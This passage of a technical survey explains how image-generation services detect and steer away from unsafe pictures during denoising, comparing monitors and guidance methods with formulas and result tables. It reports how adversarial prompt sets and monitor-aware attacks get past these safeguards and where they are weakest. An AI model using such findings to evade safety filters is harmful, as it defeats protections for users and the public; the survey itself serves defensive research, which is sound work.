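3. If this step isn't on the list of steps to check, go back to line 2.
4. Otherwise, turn the new latent into a rough picture with the linear formula.
5. Smooth the picture.
6. Run the classifier to get the probability of an unsafe result.
7. If the probability is at least the threshold, normally 0.5, change the verdict to "unsafe", end generation and return no picture.
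8. If it is lower, go back to line 2.
9. After the last denoising step, run the real decoder and return the picture with the verdict "safe".

With a single check at step 20, FlowGuard reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.90 on the five generators whose pictures it had trained on. Yang, Pan and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but their other figures are enough to calculate it. The test set for the generator Qwen-Image had 496 unsafe pictures and 200 safe ones. A recall of 87.1 percent means FlowGuard caught 432 of the unsafe pictures, and a precision of 88.7 percent means it also flagged about 55 of the safe ones, or 28 percent. The same calculation gives false-alarm rates of 8 to 21 percent for the other eight generators.

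Those rates would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the safe pictures here were unusually hard to judge. The prompts came from a collection of toxic ones, and the definition of "unsafe" was broad. Under the labelling instructions, any training picture that raised reasonable doubt counted as unsafe, and one of the paper's examples of an unsafe prompt is a request for two people kissing.

The linear formula cut decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and used less than 500 megabytes of memory, compared with about 3,100 for the real decoder. The speedup may be smaller in practice, because Liu, Zhang and Long decoded a full SDXL image in 0.46 seconds on a slower graphics card. The 8.1 seconds therefore probably includes more than a single decoding.

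#### Starting from the clean estimate

FlowGuard decodes the noisy latent itself. The detector in *InGuard*, which comes from Alibaba, starts from the clean estimate instead, so it has less noise to deal with. It works with flow-matching generators, where the state at time t is

xₜ = t · image + (1 − t) · noise

and the network predicts the direction v = image − noise. Time runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished latent. Adding (1 − t) · v to the state cancels the noise and leaves the image:

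clean estimate = xₜ + (1 − t) · v

At t = 0.4, for instance, the state is 0.4 parts image and 0.6 parts noise, so adding 0.6 · (image − noise) leaves only the image. The model's prediction of image − noise is imperfect, so the estimate is too. But in one nine-step example, the decoded estimate showed a recognisable scene by the third or fourth step, while the latent still looked noisy.

The detector is an image classifier with 88.6 million parameters and a new first layer that accepts latents, so it doesn't need to decode the estimate. Wang, Li and colleagues started with a classifier trained on photographs. They first taught it to compute the same features from a photograph's latent as the original computed from the photograph, then trained it on up to 50,000 labelled latents from unfinished generations. Training examples for the first stage are much faster to produce, because encoding a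 photograph takes 0.1 to 0.4 seconds and generating a new picture takes 5 to 28. The first stage raised the F1 on Z-Image-Turbo by 3.6 percentage points when the second used 5,000 labelled examples, but by only 0.8 points when it used 50,000.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested their detector on five generators that take 9 to 20 steps, checking once at or just before the halfway point. Its F1 score was 0.26 to 1.71 points below that of a similar classifier applied to the finished image. They trained both classifiers for the same task, so this is good evidence that early detection can be nearly as accurate as a final check.

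On Z-Image-Turbo, the early detector stopped 9.4 percent of harmless requests and the final-image classifier stopped 8.8 percent. On HunyuanImage-2.1, they stopped 5.5 and 4.0 percent. These rates probably include risky prompts that happened to produce safe pictures. The full InGuard system, which runs the early detector on every request it lets through to generation, blocked or noticeably altered only 2.6 percent of Z-Image-Turbo requests for which both the prompt and the original picture were safe.

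### Reading the generator's own calculations

Other monitors use numbers that the generator already computes, without making a picture. The simplest is In-Generation Detection (IGD), from *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). It feeds the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50 into a plain five-layer neural network. The predicted noise contains information about the prompt because the generator uses the prompt to predict it.

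Yang, Shi and colleagues trained IGD on 1,400 unsafe prompts from I2P, a collection taken from a public prompt gallery, and 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of unsafe test prompts, IGD flagged 26 percent of harmless captions. The best of seven prompt filters, OpenAI's moderation service, flagged 45 percent of them.

This test doesn't show that IGD recognises unsafe pictures. The test's labels describe the prompts, and Liu, Zhang and Long found that only 32 percent of the pictures SDXL made from I2P prompts were unsafe. A classifier could also score well by distinguishing requests for artwork from descriptions of photographs. IGD's accuracy was 91.0 percent at step 5, 80.8 percent at step 15 and 90.3 percent at step 50. If the classifier relied on the emerging picture, its accuracy should have risen throughout.

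*NDM* (2025) also uses the noise predicted early in generation, in its case to catch prompts that only imply sexual content. *UniNDM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system of this kind.

#### Matching regions of the picture with unsafe words

Wukong, from Liu, Zhang and Long, reads features inside the generator's network. SDXL and earlier Stable Diffusion models use a type of network called a U-Net, whose cross-attention layers calculate how strongly each region of the picture matches each word of the prompt. Wukong lets generation run as far as the last of these layers at step 10, then puts seven words of its own in place of the prompt, one for each category of harm, such as "violence" and "sexual". It computes

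F = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

where Q encodes the seven words, K and V encode the regions of the picture, and d is the length of each encoded vector. For each word, F contains an average of the regions in which the best matches count most. Wukong reuses the generator's own weights for Q and K. A small trained network turns F into seven probabilities, and the system stops generation if the highest exceeds 0.5.

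Each training label is based on the finished picture, not just its prompt. GPT-4o-mini labeled the pictures, with OpenAI's moderation model as a second check, and people checked about a tenth of them. Wukong's classifications matched these labels for 94.5 percent of its own test set, 85.8 percent of I2P and 92.3 percent of CoPro, another public collection. Its AUC was 0.88 to 0.95, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for the best prompt filter. Liu, Zhang and Long report no false-alarm rate. They describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but didn't test any on the same pictures.

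#### Comparing calculations with and without the prompt

Many generators run their network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, to strengthen the prompt's influence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use the difference between the two runs in a monitor called Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI). At one layer in the middle of the network, they compute

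D = H(with prompt) − H(without prompt)

where H stands for the layer's activations. Both runs start from the same latent, so the difference isolates the effect of the prompt. For each channel of the layer, CSTI keeps the mean of D over all positions in the picture and its root mean square. The second number is needed because opposite changes cancel in the mean. If a channel rises by 2 in half the picture and falls by 2 in the other half, its mean is 0 but its root mean square is 2.

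CSTI records these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A layer with 1,280 channels gives 7,680 numbers, which a standard statistical method reduces to 128. A linear classifier turns those into a single score after step 15. Training it takes only 144 examples of the unwanted content and 256 harmless ones, but each generator and each type of harm needs its own classifier.

To set the threshold, Li, Wu and colleagues score 200 other harmless examples. For a new request with score s, they calculate

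(1 + the number of those examples scoring at least s) / 201

and stop generation if the result is 0.075 or less, which means that at most 14 of the 200 harmless examples scored as high. If future harmless requests resemble those examples, the expected false-alarm rate is at most 7.5 percent. The measured rate was 4.2 percent with all three steps, but between 10.4 and 15.9 percent for versions that used only one. The harmless test prompts must therefore have differed from the ones used to set the threshold, and a real service could have the same problem.

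### How the monitors compare

Li, Wu and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison, on sets of prompts for nudity and violence. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts. They then tested the monitors on 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones, after adapting the trainable monitors with 200 similar examples. The first column of figures shows averages across five generators.

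| Monitor | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false alarms | False alarms on lookalike prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | The same, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 25.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Latent Guard (reads the encoded prompt) | 41.3% | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| GuardT2I (reads the encoded prompt) | 40.5% | 32.5% | 26.1% |
| IGD | 83.5% | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| Wukong | 81.0% | 20.4% | 18.2% |
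| CSTI | 94.5% | 5.3% | 8.3% |

All three monitors that work during generation caught about twice as many unsafe prompts as the best prompt filter, a difference too large to depend on details of the set-up. CSTI's lead over IGD and Wukong is less certain because its developers ran the test and had to adapt some competing methods to generators with a different design. IGD, for instance, caught an average of 87 percent of unsafe prompts on the three generators with a U-Net and 78 percent on the two without. Detection rates are also missing for the lookalike test, so it is unclear how many unsafe prompts each monitor would have caught at those settings. The comparison didn't include FlowGuard or InGuard.

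CSTI also requires the generator to run twice per step. Developers have trained some fast generators to run only once, so CSTI would have nothing to subtract.

### Disguised prompts, new generators and new harms

Attackers can reword a prompt so that a text filter passes it but the generator still makes the unsafe picture. A monitor that uses the generator's internal calculations has an advantage here, because the reworded prompt works only if it leads to much the same picture. IGD was trained without disguised prompts, yet at a threshold that caught 95 percent of them, it flagged 7 percent of harmless captions, compared with 15 percent for GuardT2I, the best prompt filter. Wukong's AUC on three collections of disguised prompts ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, and no prompt filter exceeded 0.65.

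Old attacks are a poor test for newer generators. Wang, Li and colleagues tried prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a collection optimised against early versions of Stable Diffusion, on five recent generators. Only 1 to 26 percent of the resulting pictures were pornographic, depending on the generator, with 11 percent for Z-Image-Turbo. In the test by Li, Wu and colleagues, CSTI caught 93 percent of MMA-Diffusion prompts on the slower, full version of Z-Image, while IGD caught 37 percent. This test counts a prompt as unsafe even if the attack fails, so a monitor would lose points for correctly recognising a harmless picture. CSTI may therefore be detecting unsafe prompts more than unsafe pictures, which is useful for identifying attackers but would also block some harmless pictures.

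None of these papers tested prompts optimised against the monitor. The disguised prompts they used were mostly designed to defeat text filters or earlier attempts to remove unsafe concepts from a model, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would withstand an attacker who knew about them.

FlowGuard is the only one of the five monitors designed to work on new generators without new safety labels. Each new generator still needs its own linear formula, but fitting one requires only unlabelled pictures. The classifier's average F1 was 0.81 on four generators it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.89 on the five it had. Among these four, FlowGuard caught 87 percent of unsafe pictures from Qwen-Image but only 66 percent from SDXL and 65 percent from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Wang, Li and colleagues leave unseen generators to future work.

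New types of harm are a bigger gap, because no paper tested a monitor on a category left out of its training. IGD and Wukong were trained on seven categories, including hate and harassment. InGuard's detector covers pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, and the published tests of CSTI cover nudity and violence. Yang, Shi and colleagues also tested whether IGD could identify the category of a prompt. It correctly classified 94 percent of harmless prompts, but no more than 67 percent of those in any unsafe category. A monitor that can't reliably distinguish the harms it was trained on may well be unreliable at recognising new ones.

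### When to check and how much it saves

Some information about safety is available almost immediately. In one example, Liu, Zhang and Long gave the generator a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first denoising step, then switched to a harmless prompt about a dog. The finished picture still contained blood, which is consistent with the main content being determined in an early critical window. Wukong's AUC was already above 0.7 at step 1 and peaked within the first 10 steps.

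Most monitors become more accurate as generation proceeds. FlowGuard's F1 rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 near the end. This improvement depended on gradual training, which began with steps 30 to 49 and moved in four stages to steps 20 to 30. A version trained without those stages peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 on nearly finished pictures, probably because it had adapted to a particular amount of noise.

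Waiting for a more accurate verdict leaves less computation to save. Suppose that 2 percent of requests would produce unsafe pictures, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of them and stops each at step 10 of 50. It then skips 40 of the 50 steps for 1.8 percent of requests:

0.02 × 0.90 × 40/50 = 0.0144

Total compute falls by 1.44 percent, not counting the compute the monitor uses. The published savings look much larger because they cover only the requests that the monitor stops. Li, Wu and colleagues report 61 to 72 percent less time per stopped request, and Wang, Li and colleagues report 50 to 56 percent fewer denoising steps.

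The monitor can take up as much time as it saves, because it has to run on every request. By Liu, Zhang and Long's timings, a complete SDXL picture takes about 7.9 seconds and one stopped at step 10 takes 1.9, including 0.124 seconds for the classifier. If, as before, 2 percent of requests are unsafe and the monitor catches 90 percent of them, stopping early saves an average of 0.11 seconds per request, slightly less than the classifier takes. The monitor would save time overall only if more than about 2.3 percent of requests were unsafe. If half of all requests were unsafe, as might happen during a large attack, the same monitor would save 36 percent of the compute for denoising.

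False alarms also reduce compute, but only by refusing legitimate users. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the monitor in this example would stop 4.9 percent of all requests by mistake and 1.8 percent correctly, so nearly three quarters of the stopped requests would be harmless. A service could reduce these mistakes by raising the monitor's threshold and leaving doubtful cases to a filter on the finished picture.

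CSTI's results show little benefit from checking as early as possible. Using only step 5, it caught about 87 percent of unsafe prompts at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Waiting until step 15 and combining all three steps raised this to 94.5 percent. If 2 percent of requests are unsafe, the earlier check saves 1.56 percent of total compute and the later one saves 1.32 percent. For most services, the later check would be the better choice, because it uses about a quarter of a percentage point more compute and cuts the share of unsafe prompts missed from 13 to 5.5 percent.

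### Reasons to stop early besides compute

Because early stopping saves so little, the case for it rests mostly on its other benefits. A picture that is never finished can't leak, appear in a log or reach the user through a fault in the final filter. Making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, so a filter that checks only finished pictures acts too late. This benefit is weaker for a monitor that produces its own picture, as FlowGuard does. That picture is small and blurred, but people can recognise what is in it. IGD, Wukong and CSTI avoid this problem because they use only the model's internal numbers.

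Early stopping also protects users of services that show a preview as the picture develops, if the monitor acts before the preview becomes recognisable. If the monitor wrongly stops a request, the user finds out sooner and can rephrase it. Li, Wu and colleagues found that the full version of Z-Image, running on a consumer graphics card, took 23 seconds to reach an early stop and 62 seconds to complete a picture.

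A service can also apply different rules to different users, which is harder if the developer has removed unsafe concepts from the generator itself. Liu, Zhang and Long mention services that allow adult content only for subscribers. A service can change the picture instead of stopping generation, as InGuard does for some risky prompts before generation starts.

An autoregressive model that generated an image from top to bottom would have finished the upper half at the midpoint. That half would contain no noise, so an ordinary filter could check it, but the filter would miss anything unsafe that the model had yet to draw. A diffusion model's early state covers the whole image, though only vaguely.

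## Steering each step with a classifier

A monitor that can only stop image generation gives the user no image, even when a small change would have made it acceptable. Guidance uses the same kind of forecast as the monitor to steer each step towards a safe output, so the user still receives an image or an answer.

### Reweighting by the expected outcome

Let y be the property a service wants, such as "the finished output is safe". At each step, the model moves from a current state to one of many possible next states. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each move, on the condition that the output will turn out to have the property:

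p(next | current, y) = p(next | current) · p(y | next) / p(y | current)

The first factor is the model's own probability for the next state. The second is a forecast of how likely the finished output is to have the property if generation continues from that state. The denominator is the same for all candidates and only makes the results add up to 1.

In autoregressive text, the next state is the current text plus one token, so software can do the calculation for each candidate. Suppose there are three:

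| Candidate | Model's probability | Forecast of a safe text | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Token B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Token C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Token A loses most of its probability because the text usually turns unsafe after it.

Two early systems worked this way. GeDi, which researchers at Salesforce introduced in 2020, got its forecasts from a small language model by comparing how probable a text was under opposite labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". FUDGE, which Kevin Yang and Dan Klein introduced in 2021, used a classifier trained on unfinished texts, each labelled with the property of the finished one. These labels suit steering because the formula requires a forecast, though they can make a streaming monitor flag harmless openings.

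If every forecast is correct, the method is exact. When we multiply the formula over all the steps of a text, the forecast in each numerator cancels the denominator of the following step, which leaves

p(text | y) = p(text) · p(y | text) / p(y)

The guided model then generates safe texts in the same proportions to one another as before and never generates unsafe ones. Any loss of quality must come from wrong forecasts or from applying guidance more strongly than the formula specifies.

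### Classifier guidance for images

The next state of an image is a latent made of thousands of continuous numbers, so software can't list and rate all the candidates. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) built on earlier work to develop the best-known solution, classifier guidance. Classifier guidance uses a gradient, which gives the direction of change that increases a quantity fastest and the rate of that increase.

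Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule for a noisy image xₜ, and then the gradient, gives

∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The p(y) term drops out because it doesn't depend on the image. The diffusion model already provides the first term on the right, since its predicted noise is this gradient with the sign reversed and a different scale. The second term comes from a classifier.

To see what this does to a single step, consider one number in the latent. The model draws it from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Close to μ, the logarithm of the forecast is roughly a straight line with slope g. Adding that line to the logarithm of the bell curve gives

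−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + g · (x − μ) = −(x − μ − σ²g)²/(2σ²) + a constant

which is the same bell curve moved by σ²g. In practice, developers also multiply the move by a guidance scale s:

shift = s · σ² · g

With a variance of 0.04, a gradient of 2 and a scale of 5, the mean moves by 0.4. That is two standard deviations, so the guided step is centred on a value the unguided model would rarely have reached. At a scale of 1, the value given by Bayes' rule, the mean moves by only 0.08.

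A scale of s has the same effect as raising the forecast to the power s. Under Bayes' rule, a forecast of 0.9 gives a next state 1.5 times as much weight as a forecast of 0.6 would. At a scale of 5, it gives 7.6 times as much.

Dhariwal and Nichol's goal was better pictures of a chosen class of object, not safety. They found that a larger scale made the pictures more realistic but less varied. They could increase the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples, pictures that fool the classifier without showing the chosen class.

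Both methods multiply the model's probabilities for the next step by a forecast of the outcome, but they find better steps differently. A latent can change by a tiny amount, so one gradient is enough to give the direction of improvement. Tokens can't change gradually, so a text system has to score whole candidates. This is manageable for one token at a time, but if a diffusion language model fills ten blanks at once with 100 plausible candidates each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. One way to avoid this problem is activation steering, which changes the model's hidden states. These are continuous even when the output is text.

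### Forecasts from noisy images

Tests of early image detectors showed that a classifier trained on finished photographs is unreliable on noisy latents. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on images at every noise level. This works, but each new property needs its own classifier trained this way.

The alternative is to apply an ordinary classifier to the clean estimate. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a version for safety. At each step, the software computes the clean estimate, scores its safety, and traces the score back through the generator to find how to change the noisy latent.

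The result is an approximation. If half of the pictures that fit the current noisy state are unsafe, the correct forecast is 0.5, the average of the classifier's scores for all of them. The method instead applies the classifier to the average picture, which early in generation is a blur that may look harmless.

The classifier's scores must also be proportional to the true probability of safety. Suppose two pictures have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.1. It has ranked them correctly, but guidance would favour the safer one by a factor of 9 instead of 1.5. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* points out that such errors pull the output away from what the prompt would normally produce.

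Flow-matching generators need slightly different formulas. In *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive a general theory of guidance for these models that includes the usual gradient methods as approximate special cases. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses a correction from a safety classifier, such as a nudity detector, and multiplies it by the ratio of noise to image in the current state. That ratio falls from 9 when the state is 90 percent noise to about 0.1 when it is 10 percent noise, so the formula makes guidance strongest early in generation.

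### Guidance without a classifier

Most image generators use a method that needs no separate classifier. Rearranging the gradient formula, with the prompt c as the wanted property, gives

∇ log p(c | xₜ) = ∇ log p(xₜ | c) − ∇ log p(xₜ)

A generator that can run both with and without a prompt supplies both terms on the right, so their difference does the job of a classifier. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans called this classifier-free guidance. Writing D(·) for the clean estimate under a given prompt, the guided estimate is

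D(none) + w · [D(prompt) − D(none)]

With w = 1, this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses w = 7.5 by default. If the estimate for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, well above both estimates.

To steer away from something, a user can add a negative prompt that names it. The software then replaces the estimate without a prompt inside the brackets:

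D(none) + w · [D(prompt) − D(unwanted)]

A negative prompt subtracts w · [D(unwanted) − D(none)] from ordinary guidance. The strength w is the same whether or not the picture shows any sign of the unwanted thing, so a negative prompt against nudity also alters a picture of a teapot.

Bayes' rule gives a better strength. Let q be the probability that the finished picture will contain the unwanted concept. The property we want is its absence, which has probability 1 − q, and

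∇ log(1 − q) = −[q/(1 − q)] · ∇ log q

The push away from the concept should therefore be proportional to the odds of getting it. The odds are 0.01 when q is 1 percent, 1 when it is 50 percent and 9 when it is 90 percent, so an exact method would barely change the teapot. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) varies the strength of the push during generation for this reason. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) derives a similar rule for flow matching, where the push gets stronger the better the current state fits the unwanted pictures compared with the wanted ones.

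### Safe Latent Diffusion and Detect-and-Guide

The first well-known use of negative guidance for safety was Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, SLD runs the generator a third time with a prompt that lists unsafe concepts, then subtracts a multiple of the difference that prompt makes to the output. It corrects only the numbers in the latent where a simple comparison suggests that the user's prompt and the unsafe prompt have effects in the same direction.

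Where SLD does act, its strength grows with the difference between the estimates for the two prompts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, point out that a large difference suggests the picture is already safe, so the strength grows when it should shrink. SLD also skips the first 7 steps in its strong setting, and the first 15 in its weak one, to keep the layout of the original picture.

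*Detect-and-Guide* (DAG; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects only the part of the picture that needs it. Like Wukong, it uses the generator's cross-attention to match regions of the picture with words that the method supplies. Matching against the words "nude person" worked badly: it highlighted parts of the background and a cat, presumably because cats wear no clothes. The researchers therefore used five unsafe and three safe pictures to adjust the words' numerical encoding until the highlighted region matched the nude parts of people.

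During generation, DAG proceeds as follows:

1. From step 5 of 50, it computes a map of confidence between 0 and 1 for every point of the picture.
2. It leaves all points below 0.01 unchanged.
3. It measures the share of the picture where the confidence is at least 0.5, and multiplies that share by 5.
4. At each remaining point, it multiplies the result by a factor from 1 to 5 that rises with the confidence there, and uses this as the strength of the negative guidance.

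The strength runs from 1 to 5 if nudity covers a fifth of the picture, and from 0.2 to 1 if it covers a twenty-fifth.

Li, Zhang and colleagues made four pictures from each of 931 sexual prompts in the I2P collection and counted the exposed body parts detected by NudeNet, an open nudity detector. They also tried prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a published attack. To measure side effects, they made pictures from 1,000 captions of ordinary photographs, with and without the safety method. They compared the statistics of the two sets using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is 0 if the statistics are identical. They also used a vision-language model to score how well the pictures matched their captions.

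| Method | Body parts found, ordinary prompts | Body parts found, Ring-A-Bell | Change to harmless pictures (FID) | Match with harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 1,070 | 3,279 | 0 | 0.70 |
| SLD, weak | 856 | 3,523 | 23.3 | 0.68 |
| SLD, medium | 660 | 3,512 | 31.7 | 0.70 |
| SLD, strong | 207 | 1,864 | 41.1 | 0.64 |
| DAG | 86 | 389 | 23.7 | 0.72 |
| SalUn (retrains the generator) | 0 | 0 | 87.7 | 0.42 |

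As expected, each stronger SLD setting removed more nudity from ordinary prompts but also changed harmless pictures more. The two milder settings did not help against the Ring-A-Bell attack. DAG removed 92 percent of the nudity on ordinary prompts and 88 percent under attack, while changing harmless pictures about as much as the weakest SLD setting. Retraining was even safer, but the retrained model had largely stopped following harmless captions.

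DAG does less well on some measures that the table leaves out. Under a different attack, MMA-Diffusion, it removed 78 percent of the nudity, while several retrained models removed over 97 percent. On ordinary prompts, it removed 94 percent of exposed female chests but only 65 percent of male ones. Its FID of 23.7 is also surprisingly high, because a method that acts only where it detects nudity should leave most harmless pictures alone. SDID, which uses an unsafe direction found in the generator's hidden states, scored 1.5 in the same test. DAG's threshold of 0.01 is very low, so the detector's output probably exceeds it somewhere in many harmless pictures.

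### Steering away from example pictures

A few words may not cover everything a service wants to avoid. Kim and colleagues define the unwanted content with a collection of pictures instead. Their method, the safe denoiser, follows from a simple fact about averages. If q is the probability that the current noisy state will become an unsafe picture, the model's clean estimate is a mixture:

D(all) = (1 − q) · D(safe) + q · D(unsafe)

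Solving for the safe part gives

D(safe) = D(all) + [q/(1 − q)] · [D(all) − D(unsafe)]

The correct strength is again the odds. As a check, suppose safe pictures average 1 at some point, unsafe ones average −1, and q is 0.2. The model's estimate is then 0.6, and the formula returns 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1, the average for safe pictures.

With exact values, the method would be mathematically guaranteed never to produce an unsafe picture, but in practice it has to approximate two of them, so the guarantee no longer holds. For D(unsafe), the software takes a weighted average of the unsafe example pictures, giving the most weight to those most likely to have produced the current noisy state. Calculating the exact odds would require comparing the state with every safe picture in the training data, and these can number in the billions. Kim and colleagues instead calculate only how well the state fits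 the unsafe examples and multiply that by a constant they choose.

They illustrate the effect of the strength with artificial two-dimensional data. At half the correct strength, some samples still landed in the forbidden region. At double the strength, none did, but the samples also missed the safe area around it.

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, describe a refinement by some of the same researchers. It treats each unsafe example as a source of repulsion whose influence depends on its distance d from the current picture:

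influence = exp(−d²/(2σ²))

The influence is 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The total push points away from the weighted average of the nearby examples. The safe denoiser applies the same kind of push, up to a scale factor, with a fixed σ.

Kim, Kim and Park tested both methods as additions to SLD and to SAFREE, which removes unsafe meaning from the encoded prompt. The 515 unsafe examples came from I2P. The next table gives the attack success rate for three sets of adversarial nudity prompts, the FID between generated pictures and real photographs, and a score for how well generated pictures match harmless captions.

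| Method | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | FID, harmless captions | Match with captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD + safe denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.6 | 29.1 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.8 | 28.1 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
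| SAFREE + safe denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 | 30.4 |

Adding example pictures helped in every case and did little damage to harmless pictures. Nearly all the damage in the SLD rows comes from SLD itself. The advantage of Safety-Guided Flow over the safe denoiser is less certain when both build on SAFREE. In that setup, Safety-Guided Flow produced 4 unsafe pictures on Ring-A-Bell and the safe denoiser produced 10. Even the best combination failed on 30 percent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

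NudeNet both selected the unsafe examples and scored the results, so the methods may have become better at avoiding what NudeNet detects than at avoiding nudity in general. Safety-Guided Flow added only a tenth of a second to SAFREE's 4.2 seconds per picture with 515 examples, and about half a second with 3,200.

### When to push

SLD starts after a delay, whereas the safe denoiser acts only during the first 22 percent of the noise range. In a 50-step generation, that is about 11 steps, so the weak version of SLD starts after the safe denoiser has finished.

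Kim, Kim and Park argue mathematically for acting early. In the worst case their theorem allows, the model's own steps move an unsafe state away from the boundary of the safe region at a rate proportional to its distance from that boundary. An early push reduces that distance and so the later drift. If the rate is 2 and the state must be safe halfway through generation, a push at the very start has e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, times the effect of the same push at the deadline. The proof assumes that the guidance always pushes towards the true safe region, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

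In their experiments combining SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, the attack success rate was lowest when guidance covered only the first 20 or 40 percent of the noise range. It rose when they moved the guidance later, and also when they extended it at the same strength. The theorem explains why late guidance is less useful, but not why adding it to early guidance should make pictures less safe.

Late guidance also damages quality. In a test against copying, guidance steered a generator away from training pictures it had memorised. Guidance throughout generation lowered the similarity between the closest copies and the originals from 0.44 to 0.32, and stopping it early lowered the similarity to 0.33. Stopping early also gave a better FID, 32.4 compared with 43.1 for guidance throughout. Kim and colleagues explain that an average of many unsafe pictures acts like noise while the model is adding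 fine detail.

Early guidance is the most likely to change a picture's layout. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that SLD-style guidance can severely change the picture if it starts too soon, and they rely on DAG's detection map to make a start at step 5 acceptable. But they found some pictures that DAG couldn't correct, apparently because the prompt triggered an unsafe image the generator had memorised. In those cases, the outcome was settled in fewer than five steps, before DAG began.

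Timing is even harder with fast generators. If a model takes four evenly spaced steps, only one falls in the safe denoiser's window. Some of these models also skip the separate run without a prompt, which ordinary negative guidance needs. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2026) offers an alternative for models with one to eight steps. It feeds in the negative prompt alongside the normal one and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's contribution to the attention layers, so the network subtracts the unwanted content within a single run.

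### Letting a trained policy choose the strength

The methods so far use a formula to set the strength of each correction. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a small network to choose the strength, leaving the image generator unchanged.

Every five steps, a probe estimates from the clean estimate how unsafe the picture will be. The network, called a policy, receives this score, some summary statistics of the latent and a memory of earlier checks. It then chooses a strength a between 0, for no intervention, and 1. The software compares what the user's prompt adds to each number in the predicted noise with what an unsafe prompt would add. If the two have opposite signs, or if the unsafe one is tiny, that number stays as it is. Otherwise, the software subtracts

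3 · a · (the smaller of the two amounts)

If the user's prompt adds 0.3, the unsafe prompt adds 0.2 and a is 0.5, the correction is 0.3. Ordinary guidance has already multiplied the user's 0.3 by 7.5, giving 2.25, so subtracting the correction leaves 1.95. Even at full strength, the correction can cancel at most 3/7.5, or 40 percent, of what the user's prompt contributes.

In training, the policy received rewards for lowering the probe's score and small penalties for intervening and for changing the latent. At the end, it received a further reward for a picture that was attractive, safe and true to the prompt. Without the rewards at each check, 31 percent of pictures from ordinary unsafe prompts remained unsafe, compared with 19 percent for the full method.

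Han and Lee tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 647 unsafe prompts from I2P, covering seven categories such as violence and self-harm, and with adversarial versions of the same prompts. The first two columns of results below are based on Q16, a detector that was not used in the training.

| Method | Unsafe pictures, ordinary prompts | Unsafe pictures, adversarial prompts | FID | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
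| None | 43% | 51% | 14.4 | 0.33 |
| SLD, maximum strength | 25% | 22% | 18.8 | 0.29 |
| SAFREE | 23% | 22% | 17.1 | 0.29 |
| Trained policy | 20% | 18% | 15.8 | 0.30 |

The policy did best on every measure, though not by much. Its lead over SAFREE on ordinary prompts was about 19 pictures, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the two methods tied at 22 percent. The improvement in picture quality is more convincing, since the policy worsened the FID roughly half as much as SAFREE did. A constant strength of 0.5 gave an FID of 17.2, so the quality seems to come from reducing the strength at the right times. Still, about one in five unsafe prompts produced an unsafe picture.

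The policy's advantage was clearest against attacks that begin partway through generation. When the attack began with 35 steps left, 28 percent of pictures became unsafe under the policy, compared with 51 percent under SLD. With 15 steps left, the figures rose to 48 and 61 percent, because a late correction has too few steps to take effect. When an attack was designed with knowledge of both the probe and the policy, the probe missed 17 percent of unsafe cases, up from 4 percent, and 35 percent of the final pictures were unsafe.

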